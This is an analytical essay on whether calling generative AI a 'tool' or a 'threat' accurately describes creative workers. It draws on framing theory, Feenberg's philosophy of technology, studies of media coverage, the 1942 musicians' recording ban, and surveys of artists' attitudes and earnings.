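# The "tool versus threat" framing of generative AI and how creative workers respond

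## The two claims and what each assumes

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, usually from a short typed instruction. People who argue publicly about what it means for writers, illustrators, actors and other creative workers tend to describe it in one of two ways. Some call it a tool, neutral in itself, whose effects depend on the person using it. Others call it a threat that will destroy creative livelihoods or human creativity itself. Despite their disagreement, both groups tend to picture creative workers in similar ways, and researchers can check that picture against what those workers say and do.

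### Models, training data and creative workers

A generative model is an AI system that produces new material after learning statistical patterns from existing works, called its training data. Developers train a text model by having it guess the next word in an enormous quantity of existing writing. After each round, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its guesses improve slightly. With enough repetition, the model's continuations read like something a person might have written. An image model learns from pictures paired with descriptions, so it can later produce a picture from a description, called a prompt.

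*When Discourse Stalls* (van der Maden, van der Burg and colleagues, 2025), an essay on how designers talk about generative AI, gives the example of an artist who posts work on a blog that later ends up in a training set. No one asked the artist. Elements of the work become part of what the model can do, and nobody can afterwards separate the model's abilities from the works it was trained on. Occasionally a model reproduces a training image almost pixel for pixel. Much more often it produces something new in a similar style, which is harder to object to under laws that predate such systems.

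Artists were automating parts of their work long before today's generative AI tools. *Generative AI and Creative Work* (2025) traces the practice back to Lejaren Hiller, who used an early computer to generate a string quartet in 1956, and to Harold Cohen, whose program Aaron made drawings on its own. Cohen wrote the program himself, for his own artistic reasons. After 2012, when a technique called deep learning made rapid advances, a small community of artists began adapting code that researchers had released. The image generators DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion reached a much wider public in 2022. Companies marketed them to creative people, and anyone who could type a sentence could use them. A backlash followed, partly because people learned that developers had trained the models on copyrighted work.

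A creative worker is a person who earns some or all of their income from writing, art, design, music, performance or similar work. The category is wide. The American union SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 people, including actors, singers, puppeteers, stunt performers, DJs and news editors.

### The case for each claim

Creative Commons' *Artists Using Generative AI Demand Seat at Table from US Congress* (2023), an open letter by artists who work with the technology, states the tool claim well. It begins with the musician Björk, who in 1997 answered the charge that electronic music had no soul by saying, "You can't blame the computer." She argued that if the soul is missing, it is because nobody put it there.

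The argument behind the quotation is roughly that a model has no aims of its own, and its output depends on what a person asks for, what they keep and how much they rework it. One user can imitate a living illustrator and another can make something original with the same system, so on this view the credit and the blame belong to the users. The signatories also argue that art has mostly been a career for people with money, able bodies and the right connections, and that cheaper and easier tools let others in. Someone can hold this view and still accept that harm occurs. The signatories themselves complain that large corporations use technology to exploit artists' labour, and they blame the corporations for it.

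The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences has made a version of the claim a rule for the Oscars. Under its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars*, generative AI and other digital tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination", and voters are to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship.

The threat claim starts from the training data. Unlike a camera, a generative model needs other people's creative work to function, and it may then serve those people's customers in seconds at very little cost. Much paid creative work is for buyers who want something good enough quickly. Van der Maden and colleagues imagine a studio whose competitors use AI to underbid it. Clients threaten to leave, managers bring in the same software over the objections of staff, and rates fall, even if nobody involved wants that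 result. If this continued for a few years, beginners would no longer find the small jobs on which they used to learn, and eventually few people would have the skills.

Organisations that represent workers differ in how strongly they make the claim. The Writers' Guild of Great Britain's *Writers and AI* describes recent developments as a "significant threat" to writers' work and earnings. A group of European video game unions goes further in IWGB Game Workers' manifesto *On Generative AI Usage in the Games Industry*, saying that generative AI is already harming workers and games and that the harm will grow if unchecked.

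Some speakers call the threat "existential", a word with two easily confused meanings. In debates about AI safety, an existential threat is usually one that could end humanity. When Crabtree-Ireland described AI tools as "an existential threat to our livelihood and art", the phrase referred to the survival of a profession. Crabtree-Ireland combined the two meanings in remarks prepared for a US Senate forum soon after SAG-AFTRA's four-month strike of 2023, calling AI "an existential threat to workers, and humans". By September 2026, some unions were deliberately keeping the two apart. The Labor Heritage Foundation's *What Hollywood Thinks About Existential AI Warnings* (2026) includes an extract from the technology site The Verge that describes entertainment unions urging the public to attend to what is already happening while the technology industry warns of human extinction. The threat claim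 about creative work concerns the end of a profession, which could happen without human extinction, so figures on illustrators' fees don't indicate how likely extinction is.

The word "tool" is a poor sign of which claim someone is making. In *When Is a Tool More Than a Tool?*, Ebert looks back on interviews from the autumn of 2023 with 74 artists working in visual art, music, theatre, film and writing. Nearly all of them called AI a tool. Some meant a tool that expands possibilities, and others meant "a tool that will replace artists and other workers". The poet David Booth, one of those interviewed, thought that AI can depersonalise a maker's relationship to the work, a complaint he said a carpenter would not make about a hammer. To tell the claims apart, one has to look at what a speaker thinks is wrong, who they hold responsible, and what they think ought to happen.

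### What makes each claim a frame

The best-known definition of a frame comes from Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993). He argued that to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement, or a remedy. His example was American news about the cold war. Reporters singled out civil wars abroad as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression, and commended US support for the other side. A frame need not have all four parts in every text, and a single sentence can contain several of them.

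The one-sentence Statement on AI Training contains all four elements. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former executive at Stability AI, wrote the statement, which had over 25,000 signatures when Isa Farfan reported on it for the art magazine Hyperallergic. Publishers Weekly's *Unethical AI Training Harms Creators and Society, Argues AI Pioneer* later put the number at nearly 50,000. In the wording that the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, circulated to its members, the problem is a threat to "livelihoods", the cause is "unlicensed use of creative works" for training, the judgement is that the threat is "unjust", and the remedy is that such use "must not be permitted".

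The table sets out both frames in the same way.

| Part of the frame | Tool frame | Threat frame |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Cost, training and prejudice keep people from making art with new means | Creative workers lose their livelihoods, and human creativity may wither |
| Cause | Individuals who misuse the technology or misunderstand it | The technology itself, and the companies that build it from other people's work |
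| Moral judgement | The instrument is blameless; users earn the credit or the blame | Replacing people with a product of their own work is unjust |
| Remedy | Learn to use it well, and punish misuse | Stop it, by law, by contract or by refusing to use it |

Newton-Rex's sentence fits the right-hand column only loosely. It is an objection to *unlicensed* training, so a person could sign it and still be content with a model whose developers had paid for every work. Someone who fully accepts the threat frame would expect that model to take the same jobs as an unlicensed one.

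A frame also works through what it leaves out, which Entman illustrates with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72 percent chose the certain option. Other participants read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. In that version, 400 people would certainly die under the first programme, and the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would. Only 22 percent chose the certain option, although 400 deaths out of 600 is the same outcome as 200 people saved. Each description drew attention to either the lives saved or the deaths, and away from the other.

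Two competing frames can leave out the same thing. Entman points to the American debate before the Gulf War of 1991, in which politicians argued over whether to attack Iraq at once or impose sanctions first and probably attack later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was rarely among the options discussed, and journalists did not treat it as news. Something similar may have happened with AI in general. *Generative AI and Creative Work* cites Jennifer Chubb and colleagues, who describe the dominant stories as polarised between threat and a shortsighted faith in technical solutions, and who looked for missing stories about everyday effects.

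Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text, such as a newspaper article, does not show that readers have adopted it, because they bring their own ideas to what they read. How the press describes illustrators and what illustrators think therefore have to be studied separately.

### Feenberg's two questions

A list of possible positions helps show what the tool and threat frames might both omit. In *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, a lecture to undergraduates in Japan, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg (2003) built one from two questions.

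One question is whether technology is neutral or carries values. Scientific study of a device as a mechanism finds only a chain of causes, not a purpose, but Feenberg points out that such study would not find what makes a 1,000-yen note money either. A technology might likewise hold values through its place in a society. Van der Maden and colleagues offer a small-scale reason to think that generative AI does. They argue that Photoshop constrains how designers work, whereas a generative model shapes *what* they work with, because it supplies the material, which reflects patterns in its training data. They grant that people who say "just a tool" are partly right, since these systems do perform bounded tasks inside a person's workflow.

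The other question is whether people control technology or whether it is autonomous, meaning that its development follows a logic of its own that people merely carry out. If it is autonomous, people would still do the inventing, but they would not be free to decide the next step.

Two answers to each question give four positions.

| | Autonomous | Under human control |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | Determinism | Instrumentalism (the tool claim) |
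| **Value-laden** | Substantivism (usually the threat claim) | Critical theory |

The tool claim is a form of instrumentalism, the view that technology is a neutral means to whatever ends people choose. Feenberg calls instrumentalism the standard modern view, one that most people hold without thinking about it, and illustrates it with the American slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." Björk's remark about the computer has the same structure.

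Determinists agree that technology is neutral, in the sense that it serves basic human needs and does not favour one idea of the good life, but they deny that people control it. They think technical advance drives history and societies adapt to it, and they are usually optimistic about this. Feenberg counts Marx among them, along with the modernisation theorists who wrote after the Second World War.

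Substantivists think that technology carries a definite set of values and imposes them. Feenberg explains the idea by comparing money with religion. Money seems able to serve any way of life, while adopting a religion means adopting one way of life and giving up others. Substantivists think technology is like religion because a society that takes it up becomes devoted to efficiency and power, whatever its original aims. Most of them are also determinists about how technology develops, but pessimistic ones. The best known was Martin Heidegger, who thought that modern technology turns everything, including people, into raw material. The strong form of the threat claim is substantivist. Its proponents argue that generative models favour speed, volume and low cost, and that competition will spread those values through publishing, film and music whether or not people in those industries want them.

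Critical theory is Feenberg's own position, which he calls critical constructivism in later work such as *Critical Constructivism*. He agrees with the substantivists that technology is never neutral, and with the instrumentalists that people can control it, though at a higher level than the individual user. For example, a country that lets everyone own guns is a different place from one that does not. Individual owners decide what to shoot at, but citizens can choose between the two kinds of country through legislation. In the same way, people can have a say in how a technology is designed and what rules govern its use, and so decide which values it will carry.

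"Tool or threat?" therefore leaves two of the four cells empty. One belongs to the determinist, who would say that generative AI is coming regardless, that it is neither good nor bad, and that creative workers had better adapt. The other belongs to the critical theorist, who would ask who designs the models, using whose work and under what contract. Some creative workers hold this second position, whatever they call it. In the autumn of 2026, the American Federation of Musicians was running a campaign, *Human Made Human Paid*, to demand consent, credit and pay for musicians whose work goes into AI. The campaign's organisers write: "We are not here to fight technology or tools".

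The threat claim is also harder to classify than the tool claim. A speaker who predicts that AI will destroy a profession and then asks for a law against it assumes that a law could work. Newton-Rex's phrase "must not be permitted" makes little sense if no one can control AI's development. Whether a union official who asks for such a law is a substantivist therefore depends on whether they believe it could work.

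### What the framing would have to get right

A simple frame can still describe people accurately, and the gaps in "tool versus threat" may not matter much in practice. For it to describe how creative workers respond to generative AI, at least three things must be true.

The "tool versus threat" framing assumes that creative workers' attitudes toward generative AI lie on one scale, from acceptance to rejection. If so, a writer who strongly perceives AI as a rival to outperform should only weakly perceive it as a collaborator in getting work done. A survey could test this by asking about the two perceptions separately. If one scale is enough, the answers will move in opposite directions, so closely that researchers can predict one from the other. If the answers vary independently, a single scale will mislead, because it will place a writer who holds both views strongly and a writer who holds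 neither at the same point in the middle.

The framing also assumes that people freely choose to use AI. In the tool claim, the person holding the tool decides what to do with it. People on the other side make the same assumption when they treat a colleague's use of AI as a betrayal, and Creative Commons reports that artists who work with AI have faced harassment and even death threats. *Generative AI and Creative Work* criticises treating creative people as isolated users whose wishes about their tools are unaffected by the society around them. It quotes the artist Rubem Robierb, for whom using AI is "not a matter of choice". One artist's remark can't settle the question, but researchers can ask workers how often the decision was driven by an employer, a client or falling pay.

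Lastly, both claims assume that workers in different occupations have similar interests. Both sides speak of "artists" or "creators" as though an illustrator, a novelist and a voice actor stood to gain or lose the same things. The Academy no longer treats film occupations alike. Its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) limit acting awards to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" and require screenplays to have human authors. In other categories, Advanced Television (2026) reported, the clause about tools that neither help nor harm still applies, so composers and editors get no such protection. An awards body's rules are weak evidence of what workers themselves need. Comparing occupations by how much their members use AI, what has happened to their earnings, and what they ask for when they bargain would give better evidence.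 If their interests are similar, the results should be much the same across occupations.

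## How companies, campaigners and the press divide the debate

In *Generative AI and Creative Work* (February 2025), Caramiaux, Crawford and colleagues concluded that journalists and technology companies do most of the public talking about generative AI and art. They studied what a curious person would find through a search engine, running 18 searches on Google and Bing that paired phrases such as "artist AI" with words such as "news" and "companies". They took the first 90 results of each search, going back to 2020, and had 1,720 left after removing duplicates. They then dropped academic papers, tutorials and any outlet with five or fewer articles on the subject, which left 188 articles from 19 sources. To these they added 19 product descriptions from companies that sell generative AI to creative people.

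The researchers labelled recurring ideas in these texts with 102 codes and grouped the codes into five themes. Each theme is a value that the writers promoted at the expense of another.

| What the writers promoted | What they played down | An example from the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Manual work | A Fast Company article called generative AI tools "creative factories" |
| Efficiency | Exploration | Captions, a video company, offers to bring customers' vision to life "in seconds" |
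| The concept | Its execution | Descript, which sells editing software: "Let your creativity flow, and make AI do the rest" |
| The finished artefact | The process of making it | A Forbes article told freelancers they could take on more work or lower their prices |
| Quickly learned skills | Skills that take years | Boomy, a music generator, offers original songs "even if you've never made music before" |

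The companies say that tedious work limits creativity and that software will remove this limit. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, one of the few artists in the sample with access to a major magazine, disagrees. He argues that someone who asks a model for a ten-thousand-word story has made only a few choices, so the model has to fill in the rest by averaging earlier writers' choices or imitating one of those writers. If much of the art lies in those small choices, the software is taking over the creative work itself.

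The Forbes example shows that the same prediction can support either frame. Its author presents lower prices as an opportunity for freelancers who work faster, but a union could use the prediction to warn that rates will fall for everyone.

### Who gets to speak

Caramiaux and colleagues say that most of the voices in their sample belong to non-artists, but they give no count. Their method made this result more likely, because they deliberately included companies' own advertising, and the rule about five articles would exclude a small arts magazine that covered AI only occasionally. They acknowledge that their reading was subjective. The five values describe well how enthusiasts talk, but the sample can't show what share of the public conversation comes from enthusiasts.

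The evidence about AI coverage in general is firmer. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) covers one quality newspaper and one tabloid each from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. It examines "standing", meaning whether journalists treat people as having views of their own or only as subjects of discussion. Business people and scientists had plenty of standing. Articles about progress and economic effects dominated and were mostly favourable, while ethics received much less attention. The sample ends on 17 November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the study isn't specifically about art.

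The claim that the press splits AI into good and bad has less support than its popularity suggests. Researchers often cite *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) for it, but Chubb and colleagues state clearly that they studied what scholars believe about the stories, not the stories themselves. In the summer of 2020 they asked 25 scholars which stories about AI dominate. The scholars described a split between threat and "myopic solutionism", the paper's name for faith in technical fixes. Positive stories were either too optimistic or treated AI as magic, and negative ones were about either a superintelligent takeover or a danger to one's own livelihood and safety. All the interviewees thought the split was unhelpful.

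For *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025, revised July 2026), Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein collected 125 documents about AI and art from 2013 to 2025, including news articles, podcasts and legal filings, and split them into 1,736 passages of about 250 words. Software grouped similar passages into 20 topics, which two people and four language models then labelled. Topics about the nature of creativity made up 38 percent of the material, topics about artistic practice and teaching 35 percent, and law and rights under 8 percent. A good deal of what people publish about AI art is therefore about whether a machine can be creative, rather than about tools or threats to jobs. For the claim that journalists reduce the subject to "AI as Threat" versus "AI as Tool", the paper cites a 2025 master's thesis about Danish news.

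Their main finding is that artists are missing from most of this conversation. They turned survey answers from 252 American artists into short statements, such as "I agree that AI art models are a threat to art workers", and used software to match each statement to the topic it most resembled. Two topics received 95 percent of the statements, while fifteen topics that together hold 58 percent of the material received none.

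That doesn't show that artists are silent in those fifteen topics. The software measured how alike the wording was, not who was speaking, and one of the supposedly empty topics is labelled "Artist Reflections on Technology". It also put statements that AI is good for art in the same topic as statements that it isn't. The researchers checked whether style explained the result by comparing the artists' statements with 750 short sentences from the public documents, and the gap remained. But those sentences came from many writers, whereas the artists' statements came mostly from a few templates and were bound to cluster. Zai and colleagues, who compared human and automated coding of the same news coverage, found that software identified topics fairly reliably but was poor at identifying people's positions on them.

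Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein found that only 104 of the 252 artists fitted one side of the tool-versus-threat framing. Sixty saw AI purely as a threat and 44 saw it purely as a positive development. Another 55 agreed that it was both.

The general public may be similar. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,035 people in the United States about image generators. Those who followed more technology news were more likely to support AI art, and also more likely to believe the generators would take jobs.

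Journalists' hopeful and fearful stories can also describe the same event. In *Thirteen Ways of Looking at an Algorithm*, Kessler, Ponniah and colleagues (2025) gathered 3,770 articles published between the launch of ChatGPT and the end of the 2023 Hollywood strikes. They presented their categories in October 2025, before they had finished counting. Under labour, the positive category is "cost-savings and efficiency" and the negative one is "job losses and lower wages". If a studio saves money by hiring fewer artists, both descriptions are accurate, and which one a journalist writes about depends on whether they are considering the studio's finances or the artists'.

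### What companies gain from the word "tool"

Companies have an obvious commercial reason to call generative AI a tool, since few illustrators would pay for a product whose maker promised to replace them. Picsart's chief executive calls its software a "copilot". Christie's, the auction house, titled its first sale devoted to AI art, in early 2025, *Augmented Intelligence*, which suggests a person whose abilities have grown. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (van Heerden, 2025) describes the backlash, in which artists objected to data mining and possible breaches of copyright. They were objecting to how developers had made the models, which the sale's title did not address because it was about how artists made the works on sale.

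Calling generative AI a "tool" also shifts responsibility to the user. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over articles that ChatGPT had reproduced, OpenAI replied in January 2024 that the newspaper seemed to have "intentionally manipulated prompts" to get them. American law offers some support for holding the user responsible. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that Sony was not liable for what people taped on its video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. But this argument covers only a model's output. Users aren't responsible for the training data, which OpenAI's engineers chose before anyone used the model.

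Companies also like to call their products magic. Canva, which makes design software, launched a set of AI features in 2023 under the name Magic Studio. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) use the title phrase for a way of talking that presents deep learning as magical and beyond current scientific explanation, yet accurate enough to reveal who people are and what they feel. Makers can then avoid explaining a result because the system is mysterious, and still justify using it because it is accurate. One of their cases is an attempt to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. They stress that the talk of magic is more than marketing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was not promoting a product, called the success of deep learning "a kind of magic" because nobody fully understood it.

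Campolo and Crawford were writing about systems that classify people. Image generators aren't presented as judging anyone's character, so the idea needs some adjustment for art, but it can still serve as an excuse. If nobody can explain why a model produced a near-copy of someone's painting, it is hard to hold anybody to account for it. Treating the model as magic also conflicts with the tool frame, because people are supposed to be able to control a tool but not magic. A company that uses both frames can blame the user for some results and nobody for others, without ever blaming the people who built the model.

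Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, point out that executives have repeatedly predicted the end of creative jobs while marketing image and video generators as aids for artists. In 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said of some creative jobs that "maybe they shouldn't have been there in the first place". The two messages may appeal to different customers, since artists may pay for software that improves their work and employers for software that reduces their wage bill. The messages are also compatible, because a tool that lets one illustrator do the work of three threatens the jobs of the other two.

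### What campaigners gain from the word "threat"

Campaigners need people with different interests to act together. When SAG-AFTRA called its strike in July 2023, its president, Fran Drescher, warned that "we" were all "in jeopardy of being replaced by machines and big business". The union's members include film stars, who worry about digital copies of their faces, and background actors, who worry that a studio will scan them once and never hire them again. A common danger gives both groups a reason to strike. It also lets actors join forces with writers, who were already on strike and whose worries about AI mainly concerned scripts.

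Open letters use similar language to reach people outside a union. In May 2023 the artist Molly Crabapple and the Center for Artistic Inquiry and Reporting asked publishers not to use AI illustrations, and called the collection of training images "the greatest art heist in history". The word "heist" presents scattered freelancers as victims of a single crime. In April 2024 more than 200 musicians signed a letter from the Artist Rights Alliance, an American advocacy group, that described some uses of AI as an "assault on human creativity". They also wrote that AI has "enormous potential to advance human creativity" when people use it responsibly. A journalist looking for a threat story could quote only the first phrase.

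Luccioni and LaCroix argue that this kind of language can help the companies it attacks. They say "AI" is a loose name for many unrelated systems. People who protest against it as one powerful, independent force support the companies' claim to have built one, which helps them attract investors. Such protests also draw attention away from the people who decide what to build and whom to dismiss.

Luccioni and LaCroix argue this but don't show that any protest raised a company's value. Their description fits a poster of a killer robot well, but it is less convincing for some other protest language. Drescher named big business alongside the machines, and the letter about a heist accuses people of taking something. The two researchers themselves treat strikes and copyright lawsuits as direct responses to real harm. Campaigners would probably do better to name the company and the decision they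 object to.

### The same word on both sides

In September 2025 the producer Eline Van der Velden was promoting Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated character she presented as an actress. After an outcry from actors, Van der Velden described AI as a new tool, "a new paintbrush". Equity, the British performers' union, also used the word "tool", but to condemn the project. *Dream machine* (2026), a book by a creative technologist, reproduces a headline that gives the union's position as "AI Tool, Not a Performer".

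Van der Velden and Equity both denied that the software was a person, but they meant different things by it. Van der Velden meant that an artist had made something with a new instrument and deserved to have it judged as art. Equity meant that the character was not a colleague and should not have an actor's place or credit. They disagreed about what follows because Equity believed that people who make a tool from performers' work still owe those performers something.

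People who use the software every day often mean something more ordinary by "tool". In *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) analysed 122,506 posts about AI from 80 creative forums on Reddit, written between April 2022 and February 2025. Complaints about crashes, poor results or unwelcome product terms made up 26 percent of the posts, and requests for help getting started made up 24 percent. Only 11 percent were broader reflections on subjects such as ethics, job losses and industry news. Discussion of ethics rose mainly around big events. Several of the forums were devoted to AI art or to a particular product, and many of the people posting were presumably hobbyists, so these figures will understate opposition among professionals. They still show that people can discuss AI as a tool without taking a position on whether it is neutral.

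Professionals who find a feature useful may still dislike what it does to their work. In *A Value-Oriented Investigation of Photoshop's Generative Fill*, Swift and Chattopadhyay (2024) examined 566 posts about the feature, which fills in or extends part of a picture, from forums for people who use Photoshop in their creative jobs. Users liked it for touch-ups and for making images larger, but felt that it made human work harder to tell from a machine's and undercut skills they had spent years on and were proud of.

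### Did artists say the same about photography?

Enthusiasts often answer the threat claim by pointing out that artists once feared photography, and some did. Reviewing the Paris Salon of 1859, the poet Charles Baudelaire called photography art's mortal enemy and a refuge for failed painters, though he was willing to accept it as a humble servant of the arts and sciences, like printing or shorthand. Equity takes much the same position in its phrase about Tilly Norwood, accepting that the machine has a use but denying it the status of an artist.

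People who make the comparison say that painting survived photography, which is true, and usually imply that painters were fine too. That is only partly true of those who painted miniature portraits, the cheap likenesses of their day. Their trade collapsed within a generation, and many of them became photographers, first on the side and then full time, as the critic Walter Benjamin noted in 1931. They could do this because every early photograph needed a skilled person with equipment, so growing demand for portraits created more work for photographers. A generative model can produce thousands of pictures without a skilled person for each one, so growing demand for pictures need not create many jobs.

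The comparison also leaves out training data, which a camera doesn't need. A closer comparison to the present dispute is a photographer who photographs someone else's painting and sells the prints, which raises a question about copying.

Matich, Thomson and Thomas find in *Old Threats, New Name?* that current fears about generative AI in visual journalism resemble earlier ones about smartphone cameras and social media. This resemblance can't show that the new fears are wrong, because people can make the same complaint about two technologies and be right about only one.

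### Recorded music and the ban of 1942

Recorded music is a better comparison, because a record, like a generative model, contains the work of the people it may replace. In his 1906 essay *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, the bandleader John Philip Sousa predicted that people would stop learning instruments. He also complained, more narrowly, that the makers of piano rolls and records used composers' music without paying them. The Supreme Court sided with the manufacturers in 1908, ruling that a piano roll was not a copy of the sheet music under existing law. Congress changed the law the following year. Once a composer had allowed one recording of a piece, anyone else could make another for a fee of two cents a copy.

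That settlement did nothing for the musicians who played on the records. When sound films arrived in the late 1920s, thousands of cinema orchestra musicians lost their jobs, and jukeboxes and radio stations later played records where live bands might have played. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, argued that unlike the iceman, who hadn't built the refrigerator, musicians were making the very thing that put them out of work.

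On 1 August 1942 the union's members stopped recording for commercial companies. The companies had recorded as much as they could in the preceding weeks, and they released those recordings along with reissues of older records. Singers, most of whom were not in the union, kept recording with vocal groups in place of a band. Stocks eventually ran low, and Decca settled in September 1943 and Capitol a month later. Columbia and RCA Victor, the two largest companies, held out until November 1944. By then Petrillo had refused a request from President Roosevelt to end the ban.

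Under the settlement, the companies paid a small royalty on each record into a union fund, which hired musicians to play free public concerts. In 1947 Congress outlawed payments into funds that a union alone controlled. The musicians stopped recording again for most of 1948, and the two sides then agreed to put an independent trustee in charge of the money. Part of the income from records still paid for live music, but the cinema orchestras never came back.

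Petrillo's point about the iceman applies almost word for word to generative AI. An illustrator whose pictures are in a training set has helped to make a product that now competes for the same commissions. The musicians used their bargaining power to get a share of the money, rather than stopping the technology or just learning to use it well. Neither frame would have led people to expect that outcome.

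Withholding work would be much less effective against a model that developers have already trained. Record companies needed the musicians in Petrillo's union because the public wanted new songs, which old recordings couldn't supply. A music generator can keep producing new songs from old recordings even if every musician stops work. Actors and screenwriters still had something like Petrillo's leverage in 2023, since studios needed new performances and scripts, and both groups won contract terms on AI. An illustrator whose work is online has much less leverage, because refusing to draw more doesn't remove earlier drawings from a model.

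Payment is harder too, though perhaps less so than it first appears. A record company knew who had played on a record and how many copies it had sold, while nobody can say how much one drawing contributed to a generated image. But the 1944 fund pooled its money and spent it on work for players who needed it, regardless of whose records had sold. A levy on AI companies could work the same way, without anyone having to trace images to their sources.

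The bigger difficulty is deciding who would negotiate it. Petrillo led a union that included nearly all of the country's professional instrumentalists. The people whose pictures and sentences are in a training set include freelancers with no union, hobbyists who never expected to be paid, and artists who died decades ago.

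## What surveys of creative workers find and why they disagree

In late 2025 the Strategic National Arts Alumni Project (SNAAP), a non-profit at the University of Texas at Austin, surveyed more than 2,000 people who had studied art or design at American colleges and universities. Creative Bloq's *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* reports that 90 percent of them were sceptical about generative AI and 52 percent were already using it professionally.

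Many respondents must therefore have been sceptical and used AI anyway. If both percentages describe the same group, only 10 percent of that group were not sceptical. Even if all of them used AI, the other users, 42 percent of the group, must have been sceptical, so sceptics made up at least four in five users.

The calculation works only if SNAAP put both questions to the same people, which neither Creative Bloq nor Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* confirms. SNAAP might, for example, have asked only graduates with jobs about professional use. If 80 percent of the sample had jobs, users would make up about 42 percent of all respondents, and the smallest possible overlap between users and sceptics would fall to about 32 percent, which is still a large group.

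It is less clear what the arts graduates SNAAP surveyed were sceptical about. Creative Bloq writes "generative AI", while Hyperallergic writes "AI-generated output" and mentions concerns about the environment, copyright and privacy. A designer could have all those concerns and still think the software works well. If SNAAP counted anyone with a single concern as a sceptic, 90 percent would be easy to reach. The figure is therefore poor evidence that nine in ten arts graduates reject AI, though it is decent evidence that few are untroubled by it.

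Using AI does not show that someone approves of it. In a short SNAAP film about the survey, one artist describes a client who wanted an AI-generated picture redone in her style. When another artist voiced doubts about using the technology, somebody told her to "get over it".

People who don't use AI haven't necessarily refused it. SNAAP found that use tended to depend on how much a person's work already involved digital tools. A creative director in the film works for an advertising agency that employs someone to keep up with AI and teach its staff, whereas most freelancers would have to learn in their own time. In a related article, Joanna Woronkowicz, a senior research fellow at SNAAP, and her team write that one question about inequality is "who has the time, trust, training, and work conditions to make AI useful?" A yes-or-no question about use doesn't separate trust, which is an attitude,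 from the other items, which are practical matters.

### Effects on people who don't use AI

A British survey asked more directly how AI had affected people's working lives. *Creative Industries and GenAI* (Katell, Aitken and colleagues, 2025) reports on CREAATIF, a project by the Alan Turing Institute, the Institute for the Future of Work and Queen Mary University of London. The team surveyed 283 people in the creative industries in two waves between June and October 2024. Respondents said whether generative AI had improved or diminished each of a list of features of their job.

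Respondents most often reported harm to their job security, which 68 percent said AI had diminished. Sixty-one percent said it had diminished how much others valued their work, and 55 percent said it had diminished their pay. Far fewer reported improvements, although 31 percent said that AI had made them more productive.

These were the three worst results on the list. The project's summary page, QM Centre for Creative Collaboration's *Perceptions*, reports that for most of the features, the most common answer was that AI had made no difference. About 67 percent saw no change in support from others at work, and 62 percent saw none in how flexible their work was. A newspaper could accurately report either that two-thirds of creative workers had become less secure or that, on most questions, the largest group reported no change.

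QM Centre for Creative Collaboration's *Use of GenAI* found that only 31 percent of respondents had used any form of AI in their work. If the survey's figures cover the same respondents, the arithmetic used for the American survey shows that at least 37 percent had never used AI at work but said that generative AI had made their jobs less secure.

This fits poorly with the tool frame, in which AI's effects depend on the person using it, because these respondents were affected by someone else's use. The clearest case is translation, where 86 percent of respondents reported less job security. One translator was "no longer commissioned to produce work, but to review AI-generated content". The client had chosen to use the software, and the translator found out when the commission arrived.

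The survey can't show that AI caused everything the respondents blamed on it. A scriptwriter who stops getting commissions usually doesn't know whether the producer used a model, lost a budget or hired someone else. People at the project's workshops thought AI was mostly aggravating older problems. Musicians, for instance, said many orchestras already played along to recorded backing tracks, which meant less paid work for players. Records of commissions and earnings are better evidence of cause, and they show losses for some occupations.

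The sample was also unusual because the project distributed the first wave mainly through its partner unions, and three-quarters of all respondents belonged to one. People who answer 39 questions about AI at a union's invitation are probably more worried about it than colleagues who don't. Katell and colleagues warn that their figures for union membership don't represent the industry as a whole.

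The sample's mix of freelancers and employees also affects the results, and this effect is easier to estimate. About 77 percent of respondents were freelance or self-employed. Of that group, 61 percent said that AI had reduced their pay, compared with 30 percent of employees. If the sample had been split evenly and each group had answered the same way, the overall figure would have been about 46 percent instead of 55. Women were twice as likely as men to say that they had less choice over how, when and where they worked (32 percent against 16), so the proportion of women in the sample would affect that result as well.

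Some of the publicity was less precise about who took part. QM Centre for Creative Collaboration's *Action needed to protect our creative future* refers to "335 freelance creative workers", but that total combines 52 freelance workshop participants with 283 survey respondents, 62 of whom were employees. None of the percentages above is based on all 335 people.

### Adobe's more cheerful figures

Adobe's *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 2,000 "creative professionals and other creatives" in the United States, Britain and Japan. 86 percent said that AI had been positive for their work, and 38 percent used it every day. Adobe makes Photoshop and sells generative AI to the people it surveys, so it has an interest in finding them happy with AI.

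| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI at work | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAAP, late 2025 | Over 2,000 US arts and design graduates | 52% | 90% are sceptical |
| CREAATIF, 2024 | 283 people in UK creative industries, mostly freelance and unionised | 31% | 68% say AI has reduced their job security |
| Adobe, 2026 | Nearly 2,000 professionals and others in the US, UK and Japan | 38% daily | 86% say AI has been positive for their work |

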